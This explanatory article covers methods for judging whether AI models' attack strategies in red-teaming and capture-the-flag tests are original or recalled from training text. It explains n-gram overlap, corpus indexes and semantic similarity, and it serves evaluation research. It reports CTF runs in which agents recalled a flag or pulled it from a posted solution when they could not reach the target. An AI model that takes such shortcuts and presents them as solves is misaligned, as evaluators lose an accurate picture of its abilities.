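# Measuring how original a model's attack strategies are relative to its training text

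## What it means for an attack strategy to be original

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. During pretraining, it learns to do this on a pretraining corpus of web pages, books and code that can run to trillions of tokens. During post-training, developers shape the model further with post-training data, which consists of examples, feedback and practice tasks. The training text includes writing about breaking into computers, so when the model carries out an attack, it may have worked out the method, combined known tricks, or repeated something it was trained on. Researchers have built several measures to distinguish these cases.

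Models carry out such attacks mostly in tests. In red-teaming, one model writes test attacks on another so that developers can find weaknesses early. In a harmless example, the target model is told to keep the word "marmalade" secret, and the attacking model succeeds if the word appears in one of the target's replies. In the other kind of test, an agent (a model that can run commands and use other tools) works on a security task, often a capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, which it solves by recovering a hidden string called the flag. In both kinds, evaluators can keep a transcript, a full record of the model's messages, its actions and what the tools returned.

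A strategy is the ordered set of techniques an attack uses to reach its goal, regardless of wording. For example, one strategy against the marmalade target is to start a guessing game and then narrow down the possible answers, which an attacker could do in many different conversations.

### A puzzle with a textbook answer

A small puzzle about RSA, a cipher first published in 1977, makes the difference between wording and strategy easier to see. An RSA public key consists of two numbers: n, the product of two secret primes, and e, the exponent. To encrypt a message, written as a number m smaller than n, the sender raises m to the power e, divides by n and keeps the remainder:

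c = mᵉ mod n

Anyone can do this, but undoing it normally requires the two primes, and nobody has published a practical way to find them for keys of realistic size.

In the puzzle, n = 187, e = 3 and the ciphertext c is 125. The agent has to find the message m. The remainder step makes the cipher hard to reverse, but here it changed nothing because the cube of the message, 125, is below 187. The agent can therefore take the cube root of 125 to get the answer, 5. If the message had been 6, its cube would have been 216 and the remainder 29, whose cube root is not a whole number.

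Other strategies also produce 5. An agent could factor 187 into 11 × 17, compute the private exponent (27) and decrypt as the intended recipient would. Or it could encrypt 1, 2, 3 and so on until it gets 125 on the fifth try. So a reader can identify the agent's strategy only from the transcript, not from a correct answer.

The cube-root trick is standard teaching material. University of Maryland course notes on RSA cover it in two lines, and a textbook chapter, Adam Mickiewicz University's *Attacks on RSA*, lists it first among five classical attacks. Competitors have also published solutions that use it. *Baby Exponent*, a write-up on CTFtime, a site that collects CTF results and solutions, applies the trick to an 800-bit modulus, where a ciphertext of only 643 bits shows that the trick should work. Real systems defend against it by padding short messages with random data before encrypting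 them.

Suppose an agent solves the puzzle with a twenty-line script that finds the root by repeated halving, with unusual variable names and comments. Quite possibly nobody has written that script before. A measure that counts matching runs of tokens would correctly score much of the wording as new, even though the strategy is the one in the course notes.

### Three questions in one word

An attack strategy can be original in at least three senses. It may be absent from the training corpus, which is a fact about the text. The model may have worked it out itself, which is a fact about how the model produced its answer. Or the strategy may be new to the world, which is a fact about history.

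The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. She calls it historically creative, or H-creative, if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit for the image even though Shakespeare had it first. But Boden adds that this credit would be in doubt if an adult had mentioned one or more of the key ideas while talking with her about related things.

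Both parts of the story apply to models. The adult's hints correspond to whatever the evaluator put into the prompt, or to practice tasks in the post-training data. A strategy can be missing from the pretraining corpus even though the model didn't come up with it, because someone supplied it later.

The girl did not know *Macbeth*, but an evaluator can seldom assume that a well-known technique was absent from the trillions of tokens a model was trained on. If P-creativity requires that absence, models would hardly ever qualify. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner instead ties originality to the causal process behind an idea. Newton's calculus was original even if Leibniz got there first, because Newton did not copy it from Leibniz. By the same reasoning, a document in the corpus that played no part in the answer would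 not count against the model. The right question about an attack is what it came from, but that is much harder to answer than whether the document is in the corpus.

RSA's history shows why newness to the world is the hardest of the three to establish. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the cipher in 1977. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had described an equivalent system in an internal document in 1973, but the agency kept it secret until 1997. Until then, anyone who searched the open literature would have wrongly concluded that the published cipher was the first of its kind. Attack techniques are at least as likely as ciphers to be kept private. A search can therefore disprove a claim that a strategy is new to the world, but can't conclusively prove it.

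### Copying, recall, lookup, recombination and invention

Provenance means where an answer in a transcript came from and what evidence supports that origin. Five terms cover most of the possibilities.

| Term | Meaning | In the RSA puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Repeating the wording of a source | The agent prints a published script line for line |
| Recall | Producing an answer or method from training | The agent writes its own script for a trick that it learned in training |
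| Lookup | Obtaining an answer or method from an outside source during the run | The agent searches the web and follows a write-up |
| Recombination | Joining known techniques in an arrangement that the model has not met | Given the ciphertext 29, the agent adds 187, gets 216 and takes the cube root, having met trial and error and root-taking only separately |
| Invention | Working out a technique that neither training nor the run supplied | The agent arrives at the cube root from the definition of encryption alone, never having met the trick |

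The categories partly overlap. Copying from training text is recall with the wording unchanged, which makes it the easiest to detect. A lucky guess fits none of the categories, and with only 187 possible messages, an agent could guess the right one.

Recall and lookup both occur in practice. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) audited 1,435 CTF attempts by six models. In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program that would have revealed the flag, but it wrote that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway. It probably recalled the flag, although the evidence is indirect, since the transcript mainly rules out other sources. In another attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target, so it went to the organizers' public code repository and found the flag in the solution posted there. The transcript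 records this lookup directly.

In these two runs, the agents recalled or looked up the flag itself. Milner and colleagues count a run as a genuine solve when the agent demonstrates an exploit and then gets the flag from the target. An agent that carries out a textbook attack meets this standard, which is correct for their purpose because they want to know whether the agent performed the attack. But the standard doesn't establish whether the agent also worked out the method, since a genuine solve can rest entirely on a recalled strategy.

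Much creative work consists of recombining existing ideas. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how people generate ideas by searching memory and recombining what they find. Boden lists making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of three forms of creativity, and adds that the parts need an intelligible link, unlike marbles shaken together in a bag. In an attack, the link is that each technique must produce something the next one can use.

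Boden's other two forms of creativity are exploration, which finds new possibilities within an accepted style of thinking, and transformation, which changes the style's rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, judged combination the hardest of the three for computers because programs lacked the rich store of knowledge from which people draw their associations. A modern pretraining corpus supplies much of that knowledge, so recombination is a plausible explanation for almost any clever attack a model produces. Finding each technique separately in the corpus therefore does little to show whether the attack is original.

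Patent law requires that an invention not be obvious to a person skilled in the field, and this is a reasonable test for attacks too. The paper on computer models mentions a program that designed a three-dimensional silicon chip and won a patent for it. If a competent security engineer who knew an attack's ingredients would have combined them without much thought, "invention" is too strong a word. By that test, the cube root in the table barely qualifies even for an agent that had never seen the trick, since it follows from the definition in a step or two. There is no sharp border between recombination and invention, just as Boden concedes there is none between exploration and transformation.

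### Novel and appropriate

Novelty alone does not make an attack strategy original in a useful sense. A long string of random commands would match nothing in any corpus, but nobody would call it a strategy. Psychologists exclude such cases by requiring effectiveness as well. *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act* (Abraham, 2023) quotes the standard definition, which Runco and Jaeger gave in 2012: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness." Other writers use "novelty" for originality, and "usefulness", "value" or "appropriateness" for effectiveness.

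The word "both" matters when someone turns the definition into a score. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, consider an airplane made of cinderblocks, which is highly original and useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful and not original at all. If the score is a sum, each earns half the available points. They propose a product instead:

C = Uᵅ × Oᵝ, with α + β = 1

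Here U is utility and O is originality, each between 0 and 1, and the exponents set their weights. With equal weights, the score is the square root of O × U. The cinderblock airplane and the reinvented wheel both score 0, while something with 0.5 for both utility and originality scores 0.5.

The evaluator still has to set O, which requires choosing what to compare the strategy against. The cube-root trick has an O of zero relative to textbooks, but it might have a higher O relative to what the model had encountered before. Kim and Runco also allow an extra factor for intentionality, which they set to zero for anything purely AI-generated. Every model-written attack then scores zero, so the factor doesn't help compare them.

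An attack is appropriate if it suits its purpose, even if that purpose is bad. Philosophers have debated this using the example of ingenious torture devices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paisley Livingston's proposal that a creative product need only be an effective means to its intended end. It also reports a harder case from Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, who hold that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it fails because it kills its victims too quickly. Red-team transcripts probably contain milder examples of creative failure. An attacking model may try something new on a target that happens to resist it, and an evaluator who reads only the successful runs will miss it.

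It therefore seems better to ask whether a strategy makes sense as an attempt on its particular target than whether it succeeded. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) do something similar for fiction. They split appropriateness into whether an expression makes sense on its own and whether it fits its context, and they count an expression as creative only if a reader also finds it novel. The same split applies to attacks. Taking a cube root is a sound operation, but by itself it is useless against the ciphertext 29. Their examples from fiction also show that absence from the training text is neither necessary nor sufficient for creativity. Some phrases with no match in that text made no sense, and some built from very common word sequences struck expert readers as creative.

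Abraham's more basic complaint about the standard definition is that creativity researchers usually have outside judges rate a finished product and then draw conclusions about the mind that made it. The psychologist Morris Stein warned against this in 1953, with the example of a child who fixes a tricycle bell for the first time. The repaired bell is nothing new, but the child may have gone through stages much like those of an inventor. A corpus search is also a test of a finished product, so we need a further argument to infer from it how the model arrived at a strategy.

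### Why evaluators care

Security tests use a limited set of puzzles to predict what a model could do to targets that nobody has turned into a puzzle. If the model recalled its solutions, the prediction will be too high. An agent that solves the RSA puzzle from memory can recognize and exploit a textbook flaw wherever it exists, but its solution does not show what it would do with a cipher that someone designed last week. Recalling the flag itself is even weaker evidence of ability. Milner and colleagues found that only 17 of 1,056 recovered flags involved recall or lookup, but their labels were not meant to catch recalled methods.

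The historical question is more useful to defenders because published techniques often have published remedies, such as random padding for the cube-root trick, while a technique that is new to the world may have none.

One proposal for making models safer is to remove documents about attacks from the training data. This helps only if the strategy depends on those documents. If a developer deleted every page that mentions the cube-root trick, a model that still knew how RSA encrypts and what a cube root is could plausibly work the trick out again. A strategy that relies on a quirk of one program, described only in a single blog post, is a better candidate for removal, because a model without the post would have to discover the quirk by experiment. A corpus search would find both strategies. If the agent can search the web during the run, it can look up the deleted pages there.

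## Exact overlap with the training text

The most direct way to compare a transcript with a corpus is to look for identical runs of tokens. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "take the cube root" is a 4-gram if each word is one token. When a long, unusual n-gram in an agent's script also occurs in the corpus, the agent probably didn't compose it from scratch. The method compares only wording, so it misses paraphrases of known attacks.

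### Two scores for verbatim novelty

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) uses two scores. The n-novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. (One sentence of the paper defines it as the share that do occur, but the abstract and the worked example use the share that do not.) The non-novel suffix length (NNSL) at a given position in the text is the length of the longest run of tokens that ends there and also occurs in the corpus.

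In their example, each letter counts as one token. The corpus is "hello$world$", where the dollar sign marks the end of a document, and the text to score is "lloyd".

| Position | Letter | Longest run ending here that occurs in the corpus | NNSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l | l | 1 |
| 2 | l | ll | 2 |
| 3 | o | llo | 3 |
| 4 | y | none | 0 |
| 5 | d | d, from "world" | 1 |

The mean NNSL is 7/5, or 1.4, and the maximum is 3. Of the five single letters, only "y" is novel, so the 1-gram novelty is 1/5. Two of the four 2-grams are novel ("oy" and "yd"), as are two of the three 3-grams ("loy" and "oyd") and both 4-grams. The n-gram novelty never falls as n grows, because any run that contains a novel run is also novel.

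The NNSL values are enough to calculate n-novelty for every n, since the n-gram ending at a position is novel exactly when the NNSL there is below n:

n-novelty = (P − (n − 1)) / (T − (n − 1))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and P is the number of positions with an NNSL below n. Subtracting n − 1 from both excludes the first n − 1 positions, where no n-gram can end. For 3-grams in "lloyd", four of the five positions have an NNSL below 3, which gives (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 2/3.

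For attack transcripts, the longest match is often more informative than an average. If an agent copies a 200-token script into a 20,000-token transcript, the transcript's 10-gram novelty falls by only about one percentage point, but its maximum NNSL rises to at least 200.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading through the whole corpus for every query would take far too long, so researchers build an index first. A common choice is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the corpus "hello", the order is:

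ello, hello, llo, lo, o

All the entries that begin with "l" are now next to each other. To count how often a string occurs, the search finds the first and last entries that begin with it. Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 steps.

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens. Their index takes 7 bytes per token, with 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the sorted list. It stays on disk, and counting an n-gram of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

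Rusty-DAWG, the tool Merrill and colleagues wrote, instead uses a compacted directed acyclic word graph, a network of states joined by arrows in which each arrow stands for a piece of corpus text. To score "lloyd", the program follows the arrows for "l", "l" and "o", finds no arrow for "y", and returns to the start, where it matches "d". One pass gives the NNSL at every position, in a time that doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. But the graph takes 29 bytes of memory per token, or about 9.7 terabytes for the Pile, a public corpus of 334 billion tokens of web text, books, code and email. A suffix array for the same corpus takes 2.3 terabytes.

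Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, gave up speed to save space. Their compressed index is only 44% of the size of the original text, and they used it to make 46 terabytes of text searchable. Counting a short string takes up to 0.4 seconds, and one of 1,000 characters can take 25. (They list Rusty-DAWG's index as 29 times the size of the text, but 29 is the number of bytes per token. For the Pile, the index is about eight times the size of the text.)

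Infini-gram mini searches raw characters, whereas the other two indexes match whole tokens. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, a search for "a" counts the word "a" but not the letter inside other words. In code, a change in spacing can split the same characters into different tokens, so a token search can miss a match.

### What models copied in 2021 and 2024

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) ran an early, broad set of tests called RAVEN in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* They gave small models the openings of human-written texts and compared the models' continuations with the originals. For the models trained on Wikipedia articles, only 2% to 3% of word pairs were novel, meaning absent from the training text, compared with 6% in the human text. For runs longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

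In exceptional cases, GPT-2, the largest model in the study, reproduced training passages of more than 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models copy such long passages when they appear many times in the training text. For example, all three Wikipedia models produced the same 100-word passage about an annual rowing race. That passage occurs 56 times in their training text, which includes 159 formulaic articles about the race.

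Three years later, Merrill and colleagues made a similar comparison for the eight Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. Each model generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens without a prompt. The human text used for comparison was written after the Pile was collected.

| Length of run | Novel in text by the largest Pythia model | Novel in later human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
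| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

In the model's text, 7% of 10-grams appeared in the Pile, compared with 2% in the human text, but the model also produced more novel pairs of tokens. RAVEN had found the reverse for both long and short sequences. Merrill and colleagues suggest that their larger models and corpus may explain the difference. Different sampling methods may also have contributed, since McCoy and colleagues let their models choose only among the 40 most likely next words, while Merrill and colleagues' main results have no such limit.

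These choices, known as decoding settings, have a large effect. Temperature, for example, controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. The 10-gram novelty of the largest Pythia model fell from 93% to 71% at a temperature of 0.5, and to 69% at 0. The study's most extreme figure, a novelty near zero even for 100-grams, deserves less weight because it comes from a search procedure that produced the same document every time.

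McCoy and colleagues also found that every sampling setting that made text more novel lowered its quality, which they measured only by how predictable the text was to another model. Evaluators comparing the novelty of two attacking models should therefore run both at the same settings. Otherwise, one model may seem more inventive only because it ran at a higher temperature.

Larger models copied more in the Pythia study. The mean NNSL rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 6.2 for the largest (12 billion). Liu, Min and colleagues saw a slight effect in the same direction with the Llama 2 models, but RAVEN showed no clear effect of size. Even the largest of these models is very small by current standards, so the percentages don't predict what a 2026 model would score.

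### Choosing human text for comparison

Some overlap is inevitable because people who write about the same subject use the same phrases, so novelty scores need a human baseline. Merrill and colleagues first tried the Pile's validation set, which consists of documents held out of training so that developers can test a model on fresh text. It was a bad baseline because many of the documents were also in the training set. Of the 1,000-token samples, 2.4% matched training text from beginning to end, and 25% shared a run of at least 50 tokens with it. The validation text had a mean NNSL of 29.9 tokens, compared with 6.2 for the largest Pythia model, so by this standard the model would have looked far more original than people.

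Merrill and colleagues confirmed the problem by calculating how long a run must be before a chance match becomes unlikely. If the next token is uncertain, the chance of an accidental match shrinks with every token in the run. They assumed that the uncertainty is at least 1.8 bits at 90% of positions, which is like choosing among three or four equally likely tokens. Under that assumption, almost every run of 23 or more tokens should be novel, even relative to a corpus as large as the Pile, but far too many long runs in the validation text also appeared in the training text. The assumption suits ordinary prose, but it would fail for a licence or a list of imports, where a few tokens practically determine the next fifty.

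The replacement baseline consisted of Reddit posts and scientific papers dated after the Pile's collection date. Its mean NNSL was 4.7 tokens, and its longest match was 66 tokens.

For an attack transcript, the closest equivalent baseline would be human write-ups of similar puzzles, published after the model's training data ends. The baseline has to match the transcript's genre because overlap varies with the type of writing. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) found three to ten times as much overlap in explanatory writing as in creative writing, so almost any exploit script would look copied if short stories were the baseline.

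New human text also needs checking for plagiarism. Aerni and colleagues looked at 135 recent film reviews that overlapped heavily with older web text and found that 101 were copied from earlier reviews on the same site and 21 from elsewhere. People who publish CTF write-ups probably reuse each other's scripts at least as freely.

### Searching beyond the pretraining corpus

For the Pythia models, the pretraining corpus was the only training text to search. Current models also go through post-training, and often through mid-training, a stage between the two that uses a smaller selection of data. A search of the pretraining corpus alone can therefore miss the source of a behavior. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) gives the example of reasoning models, which often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. In OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public, the word occurs at most 0.04 times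 per 1,000 tokens in pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, when the developers added examples of written-out reasoning. Someone who searched only the pretraining corpus could wrongly conclude that the model developed this habit on its own.

Models can also reproduce practice tasks from reinforcement learning, training that rewards good answers. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that one model repeated some of its practice questions and solutions word for word.

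*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to all three stages. The tool covers the full training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series. That data contains 4.6 trillion tokens, including 1.6 billion from post-training. The tool finds every span of a response that occurs verbatim in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. It keeps the spans with the lowest combined token frequency, at most one for every 20 tokens in the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It processes a typical response of about 450 tokens in 4.5 seconds.

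In one demonstration, OLMo solved a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one line of the solution verbatim in the post-training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have recalled the line, but it could also have done such a simple calculation itself. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output.

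The tool ends every span at a full stop or a line break. Code contains many of both, so a copied twenty-line script appears as many short matches. To measure the length of the whole copy, an evaluator has to query the underlying index without this rule.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) has the most thorough measurements for current open models. The paper compares the outputs of three models with their training corpora. One of the models is the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose pretraining index alone takes up 52 terabytes. The longest match in an output averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the models continued everyday sentences, and 25 to 32 tokens when they continued the first 50 tokens of a training document. At most 0.03% of the continuations of everyday sentences were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document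 completely, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% of the continuations of training documents.

The models often copied at least as much text with no prompt as they did when given the start of a training passage, but most of the copied text was licences, code and templates. *Mimir* (2026), an audit of a small open model, found almost no matches of 50 tokens or more under ordinary prompts.

A newly written attack puzzle resembles the everyday sentences, but one copied from an old competition may act as a training prefix, with the published solution as its continuation. Barmina and colleagues guarded against such overlap by removing every ordinary prompt that occurred in the training corpus. For OLMo 3, they discarded 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences, compared with 358 for a corpus less than a tenth of the size. The same text therefore scores as less novel against a bigger corpus, so n-novelty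 scores from different corpora are not directly comparable.

### Applying the measure to a transcript

Much of a transcript consists of the evaluator's task and the web pages, program listings and error messages returned by tools. This text should not count towards the model's novelty score because the model didn't write it. The model's own messages also quote this material. An agent that copies a sentence from the puzzle description may produce a long match with the corpus without recalling anything from training.

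RAVEN counted text repeated from the prompt as duplicated, because it measured whether the text was new at all. To detect recall, an evaluator has to remove that text. Aerni and colleagues subtract from each match the longest part that also appears in the prompt. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines research papers that models wrote from the title and abstract of a real one. It leaves out every n-gram found in the abstract and uses a different paper to estimate how much overlap arises by chance. A little quoted text still got through, probably because line breaks and hyphens differed between the two versions of the abstract.

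In an agent run, the list of quoted material grows with every step. Before scoring a message, the evaluator should exclude any n-gram that appeared in an earlier tool result or instruction. These matches are worth keeping in a separate list, because a script repeated from a web page the agent has just opened is evidence of lookup.

Boilerplate also inflates the overlap. The largest Pythia model produced a 64-token piece of the Apache software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile, and a 64-token list of Linux sound libraries that occurs about 213,000 times. Merrill and colleagues found that frequent n-grams are also easier for a model to predict. An exploit script that opens with standard imports and calls well-known commands will match the corpus thousands of times, and none of those matches relate to the attack. OLMoTrace's frequency filter does not solve this because it multiplies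 the frequencies of the individual tokens, so any long span gets a low value, including a licence. Counting how many documents contain the whole span works better, and a match found in only two or three documents deserves a closer look.

Small edits cause the opposite error. Suppose an agent copies a 60-token script that finds a cube root. The script contains 51 different 10-grams. If the agent changes one token in the middle, such as a host name or a file name, the ten 10-grams that include it become novel, and the score rises from 0% to about 20%. If the agent renames a variable that appears at least once in every ten tokens, all 51 become novel and the score rises to 100%, although the script works exactly as before.

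In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested how renaming affects the search for a code fragment's source. They replaced some of the repeated names in each fragment with random strings, then searched for its source among 100,000 snippets. With fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 44.3 and their own method scored 89.6, on a scale where 100 means the true source always came first. Their method picks out similar snippets and then compares many short pieces of code, so one new name does not prevent a match.

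The comparison seems to favour Gurioli and colleagues' method, which apparently was tested on renamed code only half the time. But its average score fell by only four points when they raised the chance of replacing each name from 10% to 60%, so most of its lead over OLMoTrace is probably real. OLMoTrace did better on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed word. Gurioli and colleagues also note that finding a similar snippet doesn't prove that a model memorized it.

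Each part of a transcript needs its own score. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo 2 model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the copied tokens in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. Some of this difference must come from length, since a decision takes only a few words. Similarly, a single score for an attack transcript could mostly reflect long commentary, making it hard to tell whether the commands were copied or new.

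After these corrections, a long match that occurs in few documents is good evidence that the wording came from training. High n-novelty is much weaker evidence of originality, because we would expect it from a renamed script or a paraphrase as well as from a new strategy.

### When the corpus is secret

Most models that evaluators want to test have secret training data. Milner and colleagues audited CTF attempts by models including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose developers don't publish their training corpora. *Olmo 3* (2025) points out that even the open-weight models researchers commonly build on are released without their pretraining data.

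When a model's training text is unavailable, researchers usually search a substitute corpus. Aerni and colleagues searched 10 terabytes of public web text for strings from the outputs of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models. Between 7% and 15% of the models' text was part of a matching string of at least 50 characters. Many of these strings were stock phrases, but most of the longest ones contained code. One match was 1,024 characters for setting up a web server, which Claude 3 Haiku wrote for a tutorial. The true overlap was probably higher, because the web text ended in March 2022 and the models could have trained on later pages and private sources.

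Aerni and colleagues also compared news articles that the models wrote about events from before and after their training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests the models had memorized some of the coverage and weren't just using the standard language of news.

A match in a substitute corpus suggests that the passage was also in the model's training text, because if one crawler collected a page, others probably did too. The evidence is stronger if the page is old and has many copies, but it is still not proof. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a public corpus in place of Llama 2's undisclosed one and does not count the matching passages as confirmed training examples.

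Finding no match shows even less. The solution may have been on a page missing from the substitute corpus, in a private collection, or in the post-training data. Exact search can fail even with the complete corpus. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model and collected 50-token passages that it could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

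Some of these passages had near-duplicates in the remaining data or shared shorter fragments with it. Others followed a simple pattern, such as counting, that the model could continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the new model completed only about 1%.

An evaluator can at least check whether a test puzzle was public. Xu and colleagues did this for 24 standard benchmarks by cutting each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and searching their indexes for each string. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings were found and "clean" if fewer than 20% were. Some benchmarks were heavily contaminated, and most of the contaminated questions appeared together with the correct answer. For a CTF puzzle, it makes sense to search for both the description and any published solution.

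If the model may have seen a particular write-up, the evaluator can compare the model's text with it directly. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by closed models with the human stories their prompts were based on, and looked for shared runs of 13 words beyond what shuffled pairs would produce. The rate was 0.63% for GPT-5.4, 0.66% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.17% for Gemini 3 Flash. The study treats these figures as a measure of overlap, not as proof that a model saw a story.

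*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes another test, which needs only the model's outputs. The tester gives the model the beginning of a document suspected of being in the training text, collects many continuations and measures how closely they match the real one. For a well-known trick such as the cube root, a close match could come from any of dozens of similar scripts. A useful control is to repeat the test with a write-up published after the model's release. The model can't have trained on that write-up, so any overlap must have another explanation.

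## Finding the same idea in different words

Exact search misses paraphrases and edited scripts. To find them, researchers either count similar words as matches or compare whole passages by meaning, but neither method can show that a strategy is new.

### Near-verbatim matching

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduced DJ Search, a tool that finds close paraphrases as well as exact copies. The paper used it to calculate a text's Creativity Index, which is lower when more of the text could be pieced together from existing web pages.

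The index is based on L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that don't belong to any matching run of at least L words. Lu and colleagues add up the L-uniqueness for every L from 5 to 12, so the highest possible score is 8. Suppose a 20-word passage contains a single match, eight words long. For L = 5 to 8, the other 12 words are unique, so the L-uniqueness is 0.6. For L = 9 to 12, the match is too short to count, so the L-uniqueness is 1. The index is 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 1 = 6.4.

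DJ Search saves time by reusing results. If words 1 to 7 of a text occur in the corpus, words 2 to 7 must occur there too, so the program can check words 2 to 8 next. It makes at most two lookups per word.

Each lookup starts with an exact search. If that fails, the program searches the web documents that share the most keywords with the text. For each content word in the run, it finds the word with the closest meaning in a candidate passage, then averages these similarities. It repeats this in the other direction and keeps the lower average. The paper gives the cut-off as a distance of 0.95, but this is presumably a similarity, because almost any two phrases would pass a distance limit that high. If so, the search allows only light rewording. For example, a run with six content words could still match if one were replaced by a word with a similarity of 0.7.

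In novel writing, human authors' index was 52% higher than the models' when only exact matches counted, and 102% higher when near-verbatim matches counted too. The gap widened because some of the models' longer phrases differed from existing text by only a few words, so exact matching missed them.

The word-by-word comparison ignores order, which matters in a strategy, so "guess the word, then check the letter" is a perfect match for "check the word, then guess the letter". *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) keeps the order while allowing for replaced, added and missing words. It answers 95% of queries on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens within 0.28 seconds. The score of a match stays close to that of its worst-matching word. For example, "bronze medals" gets 0.62 as a match for "gold medal", because "bronze" and "gold" have a similarity of only 0.63. But if an agent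 explains a trick in entirely different sentences, there may be no run of similar words to find.

### Comparing passages by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions agree, with 1 for the same direction and values near 0 for unrelated texts. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the closest document d in the corpus C:

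novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Here φ is the model that turns a text into an embedding. One embedding per document is too coarse for a reliable score, so the version of the paper accepted at an ICML 2026 workshop uses a longer procedure:

1. Split the corpus into chunks of 512 tokens, with an overlap of 50 tokens between neighbours.
2. Compute an embedding for each chunk with a small model called GIST, and put the embeddings in a searchable index.
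3. Retrieve the 100 chunks closest to the whole output.
4. Cut the output and the retrieved chunks into pieces of k tokens, where k runs from 50 to 500 in steps of 50. Compare the pieces using ColBERTv2, a model that matches texts token by token, and keep the best score for each piece of the output.
5. Score human text from outside the corpus in the same way, and divide the model's scores by the human median for that length.

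The result for each piece is

calibrated score = s / m(k)

where s is the piece's best raw score and m(k) is the median for human pieces of k tokens. The division is necessary because raw scores vary with length and subject, even for human text that the corpus doesn't contain. If the human median is 20 and a model's piece scores 24, the calibrated score is 1.2. The piece is closer to the corpus than typical human text, and therefore less novel. A raw score of 16 would give 0.8, which means more novel than the human text. A score of 1.2 doesn't mean that a fifth of the piece came from the corpus.

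### What the SmolLM experiments found

Davydov and colleagues applied the method to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public pretraining corpora. They tested models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is further trained to follow requests. Computing the embeddings took about 8,000 GPU-hours.

The human baseline for open-ended writing came from 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers in Dolma, a public dataset. The models either continued the first 1,000 tokens of one of these documents or wrote without an opening. Neither model family was trained on Dolma, but their training corpora could still include web pages with copies of the same documents. Such copies would raise the human scores and make the models look more novel by comparison.

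SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly more when given an opening to continue. Without one, the models were closer to the corpus at almost every length up to 500 tokens, although their novelty generally grew with length. Davydov and colleagues conclude that models draw on their pretraining data over much longer sequences than exact matching had suggested. This is compatible with the high n-novelty that Merrill and colleagues found for long runs, since a long passage can follow a document's subject and structure without repeating its words. But similarity to a document, like an exact match, doesn't prove that the model drew on it.

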